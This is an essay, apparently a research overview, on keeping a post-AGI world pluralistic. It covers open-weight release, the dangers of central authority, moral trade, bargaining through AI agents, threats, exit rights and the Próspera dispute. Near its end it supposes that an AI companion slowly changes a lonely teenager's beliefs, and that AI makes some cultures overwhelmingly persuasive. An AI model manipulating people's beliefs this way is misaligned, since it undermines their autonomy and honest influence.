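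In the long run, cryptography may be one of the areas that most favour defence. If a mathematical problem really is hard, an individual can use it to keep a secret from a government. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought in July that AI had become good at codebreaking at about the best possible time, because the world was already replacing its old algorithms and could test the new ones first. He made an exception for the possibility that AI can solve all the hard problems. That would seriously weaken d/acc, which relies on cryptography to let people cooperate without trusting a central authority.

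### Should developers release powerful models openly?

The case against open-weight release is that nobody can reverse it. A company that finds criminals using its closed model can block them and repair its safeguards. But once people have downloaded an open-weight model, they can remove its safeguards and keep using it indefinitely. In the formula, releasing the first model that makes a terrible weapon easy to build could raise N from a few laboratories to millions of people overnight. Esvelt's group concluded that openly releasing more capable models would spread the ability to obtain pandemic agents, however well the developers protected them.

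Supporters of open models reply that closed models let a few companies and governments decide who may use the technology, and withdraw it from communities that depend on it. Independent researchers can also examine open models, and defenders with little money can adapt them. Barak worries that the United States is falling behind in open models while closed ones face growing restrictions, and thinks both trends are bad signs for a decentralised future.

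Both sides could be right about different models. If an equally dangerous model is already available, releasing another adds little risk, and an American ban would mostly move users to Chinese models. The greatest risk comes from the first release that crosses a dangerous threshold, so testing models for particular abilities seems more useful than a general rule for or against openness. A developer could keep a new model closed while defenders used it to repair software, then release it. Releasing a model after such a short delay would be harder to justify if the danger were biological, because defenders could not refit the world's buildings in a few months.

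### When the centre is the danger

Central control reduces the number of people who can cause a disaster, but it may give more power to those who still can. Suppose a world authority prevents every other disaster but has a 1% chance each year of causing one itself, by becoming a tyranny or making a terrible mistake. Its chance of getting through a century safely is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A million independent actors would be about equally dangerous if each had a one in a hundred million chance of causing a disaster each year. Nobody knows the real probabilities, so we cannot use this calculation to decide which world is safer, but it shows that having one actor is an advantage only if that actor is very reliable.

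Bostrom had earlier warned that surveillance could keep a bad singleton in power for ever. He also warns that a majority could use surveillance to impose its views on people who now find refuge in anonymity, and that a world government captured by a harmful ideology could forbid any experiment that would reveal a better alternative. Buterin adds that central authorities often create the risks they promise to protect people from. He cites government funding of research that makes viruses more dangerous, which he thinks may have caused the Covid pandemic, and the World Health Organization's long delay in accepting that the virus was airborne.

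Robin Hanson's case against world government is more about stagnation than tyranny. He argues that large organisations, like old software, tend to become rigid and decay as they age. When a company or an empire decays, healthier rivals replace it. A world government would have no rivals, so its decline could bring down all of civilisation. Hanson also expects such a government to resist independent space colonies because it could not control them, which would close off the main source of future competition.

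AI might slow the decay by replacing corrupt or complacent officials, but it could equally preserve a bad government that would otherwise collapse. Hanson's objection is strongest against an authority that runs everything. An inspectorate that only checked biology laboratories could also become rigid, but farms, schools and religions outside its control would keep changing.

### Common control of a few things

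The same distinction allows a position between world government and unlimited access. Bostrom's argument supports only the ability to stop acts that nearly everybody condemns and to settle disputes that could devastate civilisation. It doesn't require a common policy on schools, marriage or taxes. For biology, he suggests background checks in some laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a DNA synthesis machine. Many communities could then use the results of biotechnology while very few people had the means to turn it into a weapon.

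Nuclear weapons show that restricting access to a dangerous technology can partly work. Seventy-three years after Hiroshima, Bostrom counted nine states with nuclear weapons and no private group believed to have ever had one. But nuclear weapons need scarce ingredients that governments can guard. Advanced chips and DNA synthesis machines may be scarce enough to control in a similar way, but software and mathematical ideas are not. Controlling known dangers also gives little protection from an unforeseen technology that would by default destroy civilisation.

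Narrow powers can also grow. An agency allowed to inspect laboratories for viruses might later search for banned books, particularly if its inspectors already have access. Buterin's weekly signatures and Nielsen's encrypted checks are meant to prevent this by limiting what the system can do, so that people do not have to rely on its operators' restraint. Such limits are easier to build for a single machine or a list of DNA sequences than for a general search for suspicious behaviour.

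Some communities may refuse even a narrow inspection on principle. Bostrom compares a state that refuses to one that shelters pirates, however admirably it governs itself otherwise. If a laboratory there could start a pandemic that killed billions, its neighbours could not treat the refusal as just another local custom. Pluralists who would defend the community's religion, laws and way of life would still have to insist that it let inspectors into its laboratories.

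## Can groups with opposed values settle their differences by trade?

Communities that let inspectors into their laboratories would still disagree about animals, religion, land and the use of distant galaxies. They could sometimes trade instead of fighting or voting. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) gives the example of two colleagues. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against a gun-control bill, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. The gifts would largely cancel out, so both would rather give the $2,000 to Oxfam, a charity they each admire. They agree to do this without either changing their mind about guns.

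This is moral trade, an exchange that each side thinks makes the world better. It can work even if the two sides disagree about the facts. Suppose each thinks its own campaign uses money twice as well as the other. Each then sees the original pair of gifts as worth a net $500 to its own campaign, and should agree to the switch if it values a dollar for Oxfam at more than 25 cents for that campaign. Pelc (2025), in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, likewise treats ideological differences as something an exchange can rely on, rather than as an obstacle.

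Such trade is rare today. During the 2000 and 2004 US presidential elections, websites helped people in different states swap votes. In 2012 a site called Repledge offered to pair donations to the two main parties and send the money to charity instead, but it closed before pairing any, presumably because of unresolved legal questions.

### Dividing the galaxies

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* applies the idea to space. Suppose most people have fairly ordinary hopes for the future, which the Milky Way could satisfy. A smaller group of total utilitarians wants as much happiness as possible and doesn't mind where it is. The table uses invented figures, with having everything worth 100 points to each group.

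| | Value of the Milky Way | Value of all other galaxies | Each group gets half of both | Majority gets the Milky Way, utilitarians the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 99 | 1 | 50 | 99 |
| Utilitarians | 1 | 99 | 50 | 99 |

Even a tiny minority could gain a lot from trade. If the utilitarians started with a hundredth of everything, they would have 1 point. The majority would value the utilitarians' hundredth of the Milky Way at 0.99 points, the same as all the distant galaxies it owned. It could therefore swap those galaxies for the utilitarians' share of the Milky Way without losing anything, and the utilitarians would go from 1 point to 99. A majority that bargained hard would give up fewer galaxies, but the minority could still gain a great deal.

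MacAskill and Moorhouse call views "resource-compatible" if the same resources can almost fully satisfy both. The groups might care about different places, as here, or one might want resources soon while the other is happy to wait. A "hybrid good" might also satisfy both groups. For example, people who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom could create a society of beings who are both blissful and wise.

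Trade offers much less to groups that want as much of everything as possible but have incompatible uses for it, such as one group that wants to fill every galaxy with happy minds and another that wants to leave every galaxy untouched.

| | Value of the Milky Way | Value of all other galaxies | Each group gets half of both | First group gets the Milky Way, second the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill every galaxy | 1 | 99 | 50 | 1 |
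| Leave every galaxy untouched | 1 | 99 | 50 | 99 |

The points add up to 100 however the groups divide the galaxies, so one group can gain only what the other loses. Both could gain if they found a hybrid good, a single use of resources that both value, but even a perfect one could only double what each of two equal groups gets. A hundredfold gain would require a single use of resources that nearly satisfied a hundred different moralities.

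Groups with similar values can find it particularly hard to trade. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine two people who both care about worship but have different gods, and a third who cares mostly about the environment. Either worshipper can probably make a better deal with the environmentalist than with the other worshipper.

Few people now have values that they could always satisfy further with more resources, but such values might become more common. Once people are rich enough to satisfy their ordinary wants, they may spend the rest of their wealth on whatever they never tire of, which need not be altruistic. For example, Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* suggests that some people might collect galaxies as people now collect stamps.

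### Goods that everyone values a little

People with insatiable private wants can still gain by each contributing to something they all value. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each could fill it with simulations of themselves, or with a flourishing civilisation, which everyone values a thousandth as much as a galaxy of their own simulations. Such civilisations are moral public goods, and everyone who joins a deal to create them gains if more than 1,000 people take part. If all million do, each gives up simulations worth 1 to them and receives civilisations worth 1,000.

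However, each person would do better if everyone else contributed and they didn't. A contract that requires everybody's signature fails if one person refuses, while a lower threshold tempts people to leave the signing to others. Suppose 1,000 people each value a dollar of shared spending at one cent, and a contract takes a dollar from each signatory once 900 have signed. The contract would bring each person $9 of benefit if it succeeded, but in Forethought's model it succeeds only about a third of the time. With 100 million people and a benefit of $900 each, it can succeed as rarely as once in 100,000 times, because hardly anyone expects their own signature to matter. People who could edit their own minds might also make themselves stop caring about the shared good to avoid being asked to pay.

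Side deals can also undo a large agreement. Someone who values their nation's benefit 100 times as much as the shared good would rather deal with a billion compatriots than with all ten billion people. In another Forethought example, twenty people come in pairs from ten nations. If funding copies of themselves is worth 1 to each person, funding national glory is worth 0.8 and funding "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, is worth 0.11. Forethought expects each pair to prefer funding national glory, which gives each person 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. All twenty would do better by funding hedonium together, which would give each person 20 × 0.11 = 2.2. But if one pair switches to national glory, its members each gain 1.6 and lose 0.22, so the larger agreement needs someone to enforce it.

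For this reason Forethought favours widely shared power combined with governments that can tax. A world of millions of independent communities, none of which could make the others contribute, would lose most of the gains. It might even fund less of the shared good than a dictator would, because if private wants have diminishing returns, one very rich person satisfies them sooner than millions of poorer people do and has more left over. Taxation has drawbacks too, since some people must pay for things they don't value, and the majority might choose to fund something worthless or cruel.

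### Bargaining through AI agents

Most disputes between neighbours are never negotiated, because finding everyone affected, agreeing terms and enforcing them would cost more than the deal is worth. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining were cheap, a polluter and its neighbours could settle their dispute privately. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier (2025), who works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, suggests that AI could make bargaining cheap. Krier imagines everyone having an AI agent that knows their preferences and negotiates for them. A lorry's agent might find that diesel vehicles must pay a fee to use a street because a child there has asthma, and either pay or choose another route. If a neighbour in labour had to reach a hospital, the other residents' agents would waive their fees.

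A single homeowner could still demand an absurd price for accepting a new building. Krier proposes that homeowners privately state the lowest payment they would accept, and that software combine these into one offer to the developer. He thinks this would reward honesty, because everyone receives the same price and exaggerating might prevent the deal. But if every owner must consent, the common price has to satisfy the most reluctant one, who can raise it by exaggerating. His other remedy is more convincing, though it again requires a government. Owners would pay tax on the value they claim, so anyone who called their house worth $10 million to block a building would be taxed on that amount.

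Others expect bargaining costs to fall too. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, writes that AI is already "collapsing" them. *The Coasean Singularity?* adds that firms will design AI agents and make money from them, and that much depends on whether an agent works within one platform or across several.

In at least one small trial, Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude models bought and sold on behalf of the company's staff. NDTV's *Anthropic Ran Strange AI Marketplace With Agents Buying And Selling* reports that 69 employees took part in December 2025, each with $100 to spend. The agents made deals for a snowboard, a folding bicycle and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls without asking for approval. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal* reports that 46% of participants said afterwards that they would pay for a similar service. Two of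 the four runs mixed a stronger model with a weaker one, and PYMNTS reports that a model's capability affected the deals.

Sales of bicycles between colleagues are weak evidence about groups with opposed values, because the colleagues have little to disagree about. They are more relevant to an objection from a reader of Krier's essay at Cosmos Institute, who fears that a world of contracts for everything would favour the rich because they would have better agents. Krier expects good agents to become cheap and proposes public vouchers for people who can't afford one. If an agent's capability affects the terms its user gets, those vouchers would have to buy agents nearly as good as the ones the rich use.

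### What cheap bargaining cannot settle

Coase's argument requires that negotiation is easy, that the parties know who holds which rights at the start, and that someone enforces their agreements. The parties must also have enough information, and bluff little enough, to find the deals that benefit them. The outcome will be the same whoever starts with the rights only if people's wealth and their attachment to what they already own don't affect the prices they set. AI can help with information, negotiation and some enforcement, but it can't supply an agreed initial allocation of rights.

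Suppose an evening of music is worth $100 to a bar. Its neighbour could pay at most $60 for quiet, but would want $150 to give up a right to quiet. The music plays if the bar has the right to make noise, because the neighbour can't pay enough to stop it, but not if the neighbour has the right to quiet, because the bar won't pay $150. Krier accepts that starting rights matter in this way and would leave them to existing law and democratic politics. Rival states, however, have no common legislature to assign those rights.

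An efficient bargain can still be unfair. A poor farmer may accept a low price for the right to pollute his field because he needs cash that week. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* raises the concern that groups with a head start could turn it into a permanent advantage, even as everyone gets richer. A government can also break its own agreements, since no higher authority exists to enforce them. Krier hopes that public records and automated audits would make this politically damaging, but a ruler with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore the damage.

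Some goods can't be shared. If two groups both want to be the most powerful, growth can't satisfy both. Two religions may claim the same holy place, and each may think it sacrilege to sell its claim. A lottery can sometimes help with an indivisible good. Suppose two people each get 5 from working alone. If they work together, the one whose project they choose gets 10 and the other gets 3. Neither would agree to join the other's project, but a coin toss gives each an expected 6.5. For a lottery over a holy place to work, though, the losers would have to accept the result for generations.

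### Would abundance make peace more attractive?

Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about advanced technology, thinks vast growth could make people less inclined to fight over shares. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), he asks what would happen if humanity had a thousand times its present resources. He calls the hoped-for result "Paretotopia", a future that people with very different interests would all strongly prefer to the present. A later essay with the same title assumes logarithmic utility, so every doubling of wealth is worth the same.

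Suppose two powers each hold half of the world's resources. If the total never grows, seizing 90% raises a power's utility by ln 1.8, or about 0.6, while keeping the peace adds nothing. If the total grows a thousandfold, an equal split raises its utility by ln 1,000, or about 6.9, and taking 90% raises it by ln 1,800, or about 7.5. If failure left the power with what it had at the start, the attempt would be worthwhile only with at least a 92% chance of success. If failure also destroyed some of those initial resources, the attempt would be even less attractive.

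This result depends on diminishing returns. If a power's utility rose in proportion to its resources, a 56% chance of winning would be enough to make fighting worthwhile. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect enormous wealth to shift spending towards wants that don't have diminishing returns. The growth that is supposed to calm people down could therefore make them more willing to fight.

Abundance also does not stop each side from fearing the other. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* accepts that growth changes motives but does not by itself provide security, which also requires effective defences and ways to verify that nobody is preparing to attack. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* warns of a "last scramble" for position before abundance arrives.

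Some deals are possible only before anyone knows who will win. Two powers that each have an even chance of ending up with everything may both prefer a guaranteed half, just as homeowners prefer insurance to the risk of losing a house. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* warns that once one power has pulled ahead, it is too late to negotiate. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* argues that agreements between major powers to share resources could make the future more pluralistic. But a deal made early can't reflect what people learn later, and the winner would have to keep its promise when it no longer needed the loser.

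### Threats

The main objection to relying on trade is that bargaining gives people a reason to threaten harm. Suppose that Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. If they couldn't bargain, Alice would have no reason to mistreat any animals. But once she knows what Bob would pay, she can commit to mistreating vast numbers of them unless he hands over his resources. If he pays, she spends the resources on things he considers worthless. If he refuses, she may carry out the threat. Either way, Bob would prefer that they had never been able to bargain.

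Carrying out even a few threats could be very costly. If people use a fraction f of all resources to carry out threats, and harm produced with a unit of resources counts w times as much as the good it could have produced, the future's value is

(1 − f) − w·f.

When f is 1%, the value falls from 1 to 0.89 if w is 10, and to zero if w is 99. Such a high weight is possible because some harms may take far fewer resources to produce than any good that would make up for them.

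MacAskill and Moorhouse consider whether trade would lead to a "mostly great" future, one that achieves most of the value it could, if threats used up a small but meaningful share of resources. Their answer depends on which moral view is correct.

| What the correct moral view implies | Would trade lead to a mostly great future? |
|---|---|
| Value has a ceiling, and goods can make up for bads | Likely |
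| Value has a ceiling, but bads weigh much more than goods | Unlikely |
| Value has a ceiling, and goods and bads count separately | Unlikely, and the future could be worse than nothing |
| Value has no ceiling, and bads don't weigh much more than goods | Uncertain, and unlikely if other groups' aims are incompatible |
| Value has no ceiling, and bads weigh much more than goods | Unlikely |

When goods and bads count separately, the value of the goods soon reaches its upper limit, and after that nothing can make up for further harm. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that if people could prevent threats, trade would fall short only on views whose demand for resources has no limit. They conclude that it is worth giving up a lot to prevent threats. They also recommend setting aside at least a small share of resources for views that are easy to satisfy.

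A ban on threats would be hard to enforce because a threat can look like an ordinary offer. In another of Ord's examples, Victoria agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if her friend Paul becomes a vegetarian. She can check whether he eats meat, but not whether he would have given it up anyway. Someone else might start eating meat just to be paid to stop. Ord replies that people would stop making such offers if they thought they made things worse. This answer works for voluntary payments, but the victim of a threat can't avoid it by refusing to make offers. MacAskill and Moorhouse also doubt that groups with different values would all accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats.

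Forethought is less worried about threats against groups that fund shared goods. It thinks cooperation might make such groups easier to threaten, but that they would probably still gain overall by their own standards. People who care most about preventing harm might not gain overall, since they would bear more of the risk and get less of the benefit.

### When nobody has to trade

Trade can achieve little if a few people hold all the power, since they may include nobody with the correct values. MacAskill said in a discussion of his work for Forethought that under a dictator there is nobody left to trade with. One reader replied that this overlooks acausal trade, in which parties who can't communicate cooperate by working out what the other would do. For example, a dictator might fund widely valued goods, expecting similar minds elsewhere in the universe to do the same. The reader feared that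 competition in a decentralised world could derail the philosophical progress needed to make such trades. The argument from acausal trade relies on contested theories of rational choice, and the dictator would have to accept them.

Majority rule can block trade even when power is widely spread. MacAskill compares this to the ban on MDMA and psychedelic drugs in most rich countries, which someone who values only pleasure might see as a ban on the best goods money can buy. In the first galaxy example, the majority cared so little about distant galaxies that it would have traded them all for a hundredth of the Milky Way. It could instead vote to keep everyone out of them, in which case the majority would give up at most 1 point and the utilitarians would lose 99.

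## What would keep communities free to differ and people free to leave?

People who lose a vote or fail to reach a bargain may still be able to move somewhere that suits them better. Nozick's framework relies on this, as do liberal pluralists who hope that exit rights will stop anyone from imposing a utopia on others. Whether exit rights are enough depends on how easily people can leave and on who stops a community from keeping them in.

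### Voting with one's feet

Tiebout (1956) argued in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* that people reveal their preferences for local services by choosing where to live. He was replying to some economists who had argued that no market could reveal how much people want public goods such as parks and police, because anyone can understate what they want, pay less tax and still enjoy the park. In Tiebout's theory, a family that wants good schools moves to a town that spends heavily on them, and a golfer picks a town with a municipal course. The more towns there are and the more they differ, the closer people come to getting what they want, even if no town changes its policies.

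Tiebout called his model extreme. It makes seven assumptions, and each could fail.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| People can move freely, and their preferences are fixed | Moving is costly, and communities shape what their members want |
| People know how communities differ | Some communities hide the alternatives |
| There are many communities | Existing states already own nearly all the land |
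| Jobs tie nobody to a place, as if everyone lived on dividends | Most people need wages |
| One community's services don't affect its neighbours | Pollution and epidemics cross borders |
| Each set of services has a best size of population | A community of digital minds might have no such limit |
| Communities that are too small seek residents, and those that are too large do the opposite | A community may reject people because of who they are |

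"A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures" (1956) assumed that jobs don't restrict where people live. That would be closer to the truth than it was in 1956 if AI did most of the work and everyone owned a share of it. But people without shares might be unable to move at all.

A community's best size limits how many people can have their first choice. In Tiebout's example, residents with certain tastes do best in a town of 13,000 with 500 yards of beach. If only 600 yards of beach are available, there is room for just one such town, and anyone else who wants that life has to accept the nearest substitute. Tiebout also considered a version with infinitely many communities and no best size. Everyone then gets exactly what they want, but perhaps only because each person becomes their own municipal government, a solution he called trite.

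The economist Albert Hirschman called leaving "exit" and called complaining, protesting and voting "voice". Exit can weaken voice. When the parents who care most about a bad school move away, the school loses the people most likely to improve it. But the two can also reinforce each other. Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (published online in 2011) describes how mass flight to the West and growing demonstrations at home together brought down East Germany's communist regime in 1989.

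### A world designed for leaving

In his 2014 Slate Star Codex post *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism*, Scott Alexander imagined a world built around the freedom to leave. A wizard discovers a chain of empty islands and gives a ship to any group large enough to start a colony. Conservative Christians, social justice activists and people who want to lose weight all found communities with their own charters. A central government, UniGov, stops them from invading one another or doing other serious harm, such as through carbon emissions. It also stops them from broadcasting unwanted media at each other, so a community that rejects modern technology can keep television out.

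UniGov's most important job is to protect children. If the daughter of conservative Christians turns out to be an atheist and a lesbian, she can go to a UniGov embassy and get a free ticket to another island. UniGov will use overwhelming force against anyone who tries to stop her. Every child must also take a UniGov class about the other communities and how to reach them. The capital admits anyone, so people can leave even if no other community will take them. People who like none of the islands can gather supporters and ask for a ship.

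Alexander describes UniGov as doing very little, but it would have to decide how parents may bring up children, what counts as an unbiased view of the world, and which effects on neighbours are harmful. He proposed separate islands partly because arguments about indirect harm never end. UniGov would still have to settle some of them, such as whether an island of casinos harms the island whose residents gamble there.

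Alexander also doubted that people would use their freedom to leave. American states differ considerably in taxes, schools and gun laws, and moving between them takes little more than a car and a rented room. Yet few Americans move for political reasons, and hardly any of those who threaten to move to Canada do so. They stay because they have jobs, friends, families and houses where they are.

A small number of movers might be enough, however. *Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory*, which draws on a survey of more than 500 households, argues that a minority of well-informed residents can make local governments compete. If a town improves its schools to attract them, everyone's children benefit. But this protects other residents only if the town can't treat them differently. A government that used AI to predict who was likely to leave could offer those people tax breaks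 and neglect the rest.

People do move when they are badly oppressed. Alexander mentions the Jews who left Eastern Europe and the Black Americans who left the South. Moving helped the Black Americans who left, but segregation continued for those who stayed until federal courts and laws overrode the southern states.

### What people need in order to leave

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Association* summarises four conditions that the political theorist William Galston proposed for a meaningful right of exit. A person must know that alternatives exist, be able to assess them, be free from brainwashing, and be able to take part in another way of life. Someone who wants to leave a country also needs money and another country willing to accept them.

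These conditions affect even people who never leave. Suppose that someone believes life elsewhere would be worth U, that another community will admit them with probability p, and that trying to leave costs C. If a refusal is worth nothing to them, they will stay as long as they value life at home at more than

p × U − C.

A ruler who wants to keep them can therefore treat them almost that badly. The table uses invented figures.

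| Situation | p | U | C | Value of life at home below which they leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free ticket and a guaranteed welcome | 1 | 100 | 5 | 95 |
| Only a 50% chance of admission | 0.5 | 100 | 5 | 45 |
| Leaving means losing family and savings | 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| They believe that life outside is terrible | 1 | 20 | 5 | 15 |

Some communities depend on it being hard to leave. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2017) quotes an account of traditional Romani law, whose purity rules treat all outsiders as unclean. Romani courts can enforce their judgements by threatening expulsion, because members see no tolerable life elsewhere. Outsiders' prejudice against Roma makes the threat stronger. Making it easier to leave would help members whom the courts treated unfairly, but it would also make it harder for the courts to govern without police or prisons.

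Private individuals can also close off somebody's options by acting together. Crooked Timber's *Thinking About Groups* (2017) describes a hypothetical case in which white residents shun one family, and then any white neighbour who refuses to join in. Each resident is exercising an ordinary freedom to choose their company, but the result could be a stable system resembling apartheid, with no practical way out for the people it excludes. A law that only stopped communities from physically detaining people would not prevent this.

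### Communities that restrict their members

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas thinks a bare right to leave is enough. *The liberal archipelago* (Kukathas, 2003) makes freedom of association the fundamental principle of a free society and would let communities live by illiberal rules. He considers members free to leave as long as nobody physically restrains them, however hard leaving would be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, on this view, a wife who is very poor, psychologically tormented by her husband and terrified of the outside world is still free to leave him.

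*Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (Norton, 2021) contrasts Kukathas with Will Kymlicka, another theorist of multiculturalism. Kymlicka defends minority cultures but also thinks people must be free to question them, so he would not tolerate a community that denied girls an education. Kukathas treats toleration as the first principle because it respects people's consciences and keeps the peace between groups that disagree.

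The feminist philosopher Susan Okin argued that this leaves many women unprotected. Most cultures are patriarchal, she wrote, and many minorities that claim group rights are more patriarchal than the societies around them. Some give girls less schooling than boys and no say in whom they marry. In *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002), Okin considered whether women can realistically leave such groups. A woman with little education, no money and no experience of life outside may have a right to leave that she cannot use. Okin also thought that women should have a real say within their communities. The right to leave does little for a devout Catholic who wants women to have more authority in the Church.

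Kukathas (2001), in *Is feminism bad for multiculturalism?*, agrees with Okin that feminism and multiculturalism conflict, but gives priority to tolerating minority cultures. He would not grant these groups special rights or many of the protections they often seek. Kukathas is mainly concerned with whether anyone physically stops people from leaving. Okin also considers how much a woman would lose by leaving and whether she has had a fair chance to judge what life elsewhere would be like.

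Baccarini and Perhat (2021), in *Living According to Conscience*, share Kukathas's aim of protecting conscience but think freedom of exit does not protect it well enough, because someone who must choose between her beliefs and her family loses a great deal either way. State intervention can fail her too. *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability* (2022) argues that many minority women would reject a "liberation" that sends their relatives to prison. Schooling, shelters and an income of her own would let a woman leave without forcing her to, and might also lead her family to take her complaints more seriously.

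### Children and minds designed to stay

Even a generous exit right does little for young children, who depend on the adults they might need to leave. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents, whose Christian community restricts modern technology, to take their children out of school after eighth grade, at about fourteen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richard Arneson and Ian Shapiro objected that this could leave the children poorly prepared to take part in the wider political community. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to an "open future", which requires enough education to choose a life that suits them.

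The Amish baptise only people old enough to choose, and most children who grow up Amish join the church. They may join because the life suits them or because eight years of school have prepared them for little else, and their staying does not show which.

But governments can abuse the idea of an open future. In Xinjiang, the Chinese state has banned people under 18 from mosques and stopped Uighur pupils from using their own language in class, and has defended this partly as a way to keep young people's options open. Cases like this make Kukathas's distrust of intervention look more reasonable. UniGov's compulsory class is a more modest response, since children learn about other ways of life without losing their own, though whoever writes the syllabus could still slant it.

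Advanced AI could make the problem harder because people could be designed never to want to leave, as in the extreme form of Ramsahoye's enclosure. They could know all about other communities, hold free tickets there and still stay, however badly the state treated them. Exit rights protect people only if their wishes are at least partly independent of the community. Protecting designed minds would require rules about which minds anyone may create, enforced before those minds exist. It would be hard to say where such rules should begin, since parents also try to shape what their children want.

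A digital mind that wanted to leave its community would need a host willing to admit it and provide the computing power to run it. If only a copy moved, the original would still be unable to leave. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* notes that the meaning of exit becomes unclear for digital minds, and for interstellar travellers whose destination may be unrecognisable by the time they arrive.

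### Walls that protect and walls that imprison

Ramsahoye wants communities to keep their own cultures while people and ideas cross their borders easily. In a section of the same article, Aaron Aggarwal explains why this is difficult. Closing borders and filtering information can protect a community from being absorbed by an outside culture, but these measures also trap members, silence dissent and prevent the community from learning from others. Reopening brings back the risk of absorption. Aggarwal calls this the symmetry problem.

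A closed world could develop without any government choosing it. If AI made some cultures extremely persuasive, communities that stayed open would lose their members or their customs, while those that shut themselves off would survive. After a few generations, most of the remaining distinct cultures would be closed.

Contact between cultures has both destroyed traditions and ended cruel practices. Ramsahoye mentions the East India Company's ban on sati, the Hindu custom of burning widows. An empire imposed the ban on people it ruled, so the example supports both the case for allowing outside influence and the fear of it.

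Aggarwal thinks that if the symmetry problem has a solution, it is to make defences selective. A community could treat contact differently depending on who starts it, blocking advertising that outsiders send to its members but letting members look up anything they like. It could also turn newcomers away without preventing anyone from leaving. Both rules restrict outsiders more than members, which eases the symmetry problem but doesn't remove it. A lonely teenager, for example, might seek out a friendly AI companion that then slowly changes the teenager's beliefs. Members also need private access to the outside world, which a community that runs its own network can easily deny them.

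Ramsahoye thinks expansionist cultures may have to be excluded from the shared system, or even eliminated, if persuasion remains stronger than any selective defence. That would give someone the power to decide which cultures are too persuasive to tolerate. A manipulative culture would be hard to distinguish from one that attracted converts by offering a better life, and rulers who were losing citizens to the second kind would have a strong incentive to call it manipulative.

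### The authority that nobody can leave

Someone has to stop a community from trapping its members. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* points out that an authority able to overrule every community must be one that nobody can leave. Otherwise, a community that wanted to imprison its members could withdraw. Adding a second authority to supervise the first doesn't solve the problem, because nobody could be allowed to leave the second one either. In Alexander's world, the authority is UniGov. People who dislike it can move to its capital or any of the islands, but it governs them all.

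People can't leave the highest authority, which guarantees their right to leave communities, so that right gives them little protection against it. Liberal states already have this problem, because everyone lives under some state's jurisdiction. Moving online doesn't avoid it. In *Cyber-Libertarian Exit*, Grimmelmann (2025) argues that online communities above a moderate size all tend to develop a bureaucracy to moderate content. People therefore need a voice in the highest authority, through elections, independent courts and strict limits on its powers.

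Rival powers can sometimes protect exit without a common authority. In 1989, East Germans could leave through Hungary, which had opened its border with Austria, and West Germany accepted them as citizens. The Soviet Union might have stopped the revolution by sending troops, but it chose not to. Because this outcome depended on Soviet restraint, it is an unreliable model for a world where one power has a decisive strategic advantage. Ramsahoye hopes for a largely self-enforcing system, in which every state does best by supporting open borders, but does not show how to build one.

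The charter city of Próspera shows how insecure a new community can be when it depends on a higher authority. Honduras began allowing semi-autonomous zones like it, called ZEDEs, in 2013. According to Pacific Research Institute's *Free cities in Honduras under attack by left-wing regime*, the zones remained subject to the national constitution and criminal code. Honduras Próspera's *Claimants’ Memorial on the Merits* (2025) states that Honduras guaranteed their legal framework for 50 years and that the Supreme Court upheld it in 2014. A new left-wing government revoked the framework in 2022.

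In September 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the law behind the zones was unconstitutional. Stabroek News' *Honduras top court declares self-governing ZEDE zones unconstitutional* (2024) reports that the ruling prohibited new zones, but the court had yet to explain what would happen to existing ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Prospera Declared Unconstitutional* attributes the reversal to a change in control of the court, which conservatives had packed before it approved the zones and their opponents later filled with their own supporters. President Xiomara Castro defended the ruling as a refusal to sell off national territory and sovereignty.

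Próspera took its case to ICSID, a World Bank arbitration centre. It is claiming $10.8 billion, roughly a quarter of Honduras's annual output, according to IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026). Honduras left ICSID in 2024 during the dispute but has ratified its membership again under a new conservative government, LatinNews' *In brief* (2026) reported in July. The case was continuing in March 2026, when the tribunal ruled in ICSID's *Procedural Order No 6* (2026) on whether to hear some objections to its jurisdiction separately.

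An outside tribunal may make it expensive for a state to break its promises, but damages would not restore Próspera's right to govern itself. Investors brought the claim, and a resident with a complaint against Próspera would need a different court. The opponents also have a point, since a government that packs a court to approve a zone has not shown that the country consents to it. Ramsahoye considers charter cities the closest thing to a right to found new societies, but this case suggests they still depend heavily on who wins the host country's next election.

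### Belonging to several communities at once

Societies can accommodate differences without splitting into separate territories. Glen Weyl, an economist, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, defend one way of doing this in their book *Plurality*. Vitalik Buterin's *Plurality philosophy in an incredibly oversized nutshell* (2024) compares their approach with the "network states" of the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan, who wants like-minded people to build new institutions of their own. Buterin's example is lab-grown meat, which Florida had just banned. He imagines Srinivasan asking how people who want it could have their own city, and Weyl and Tang asking how everyone could be free to eat it or avoid it while still cooperating on everything else.

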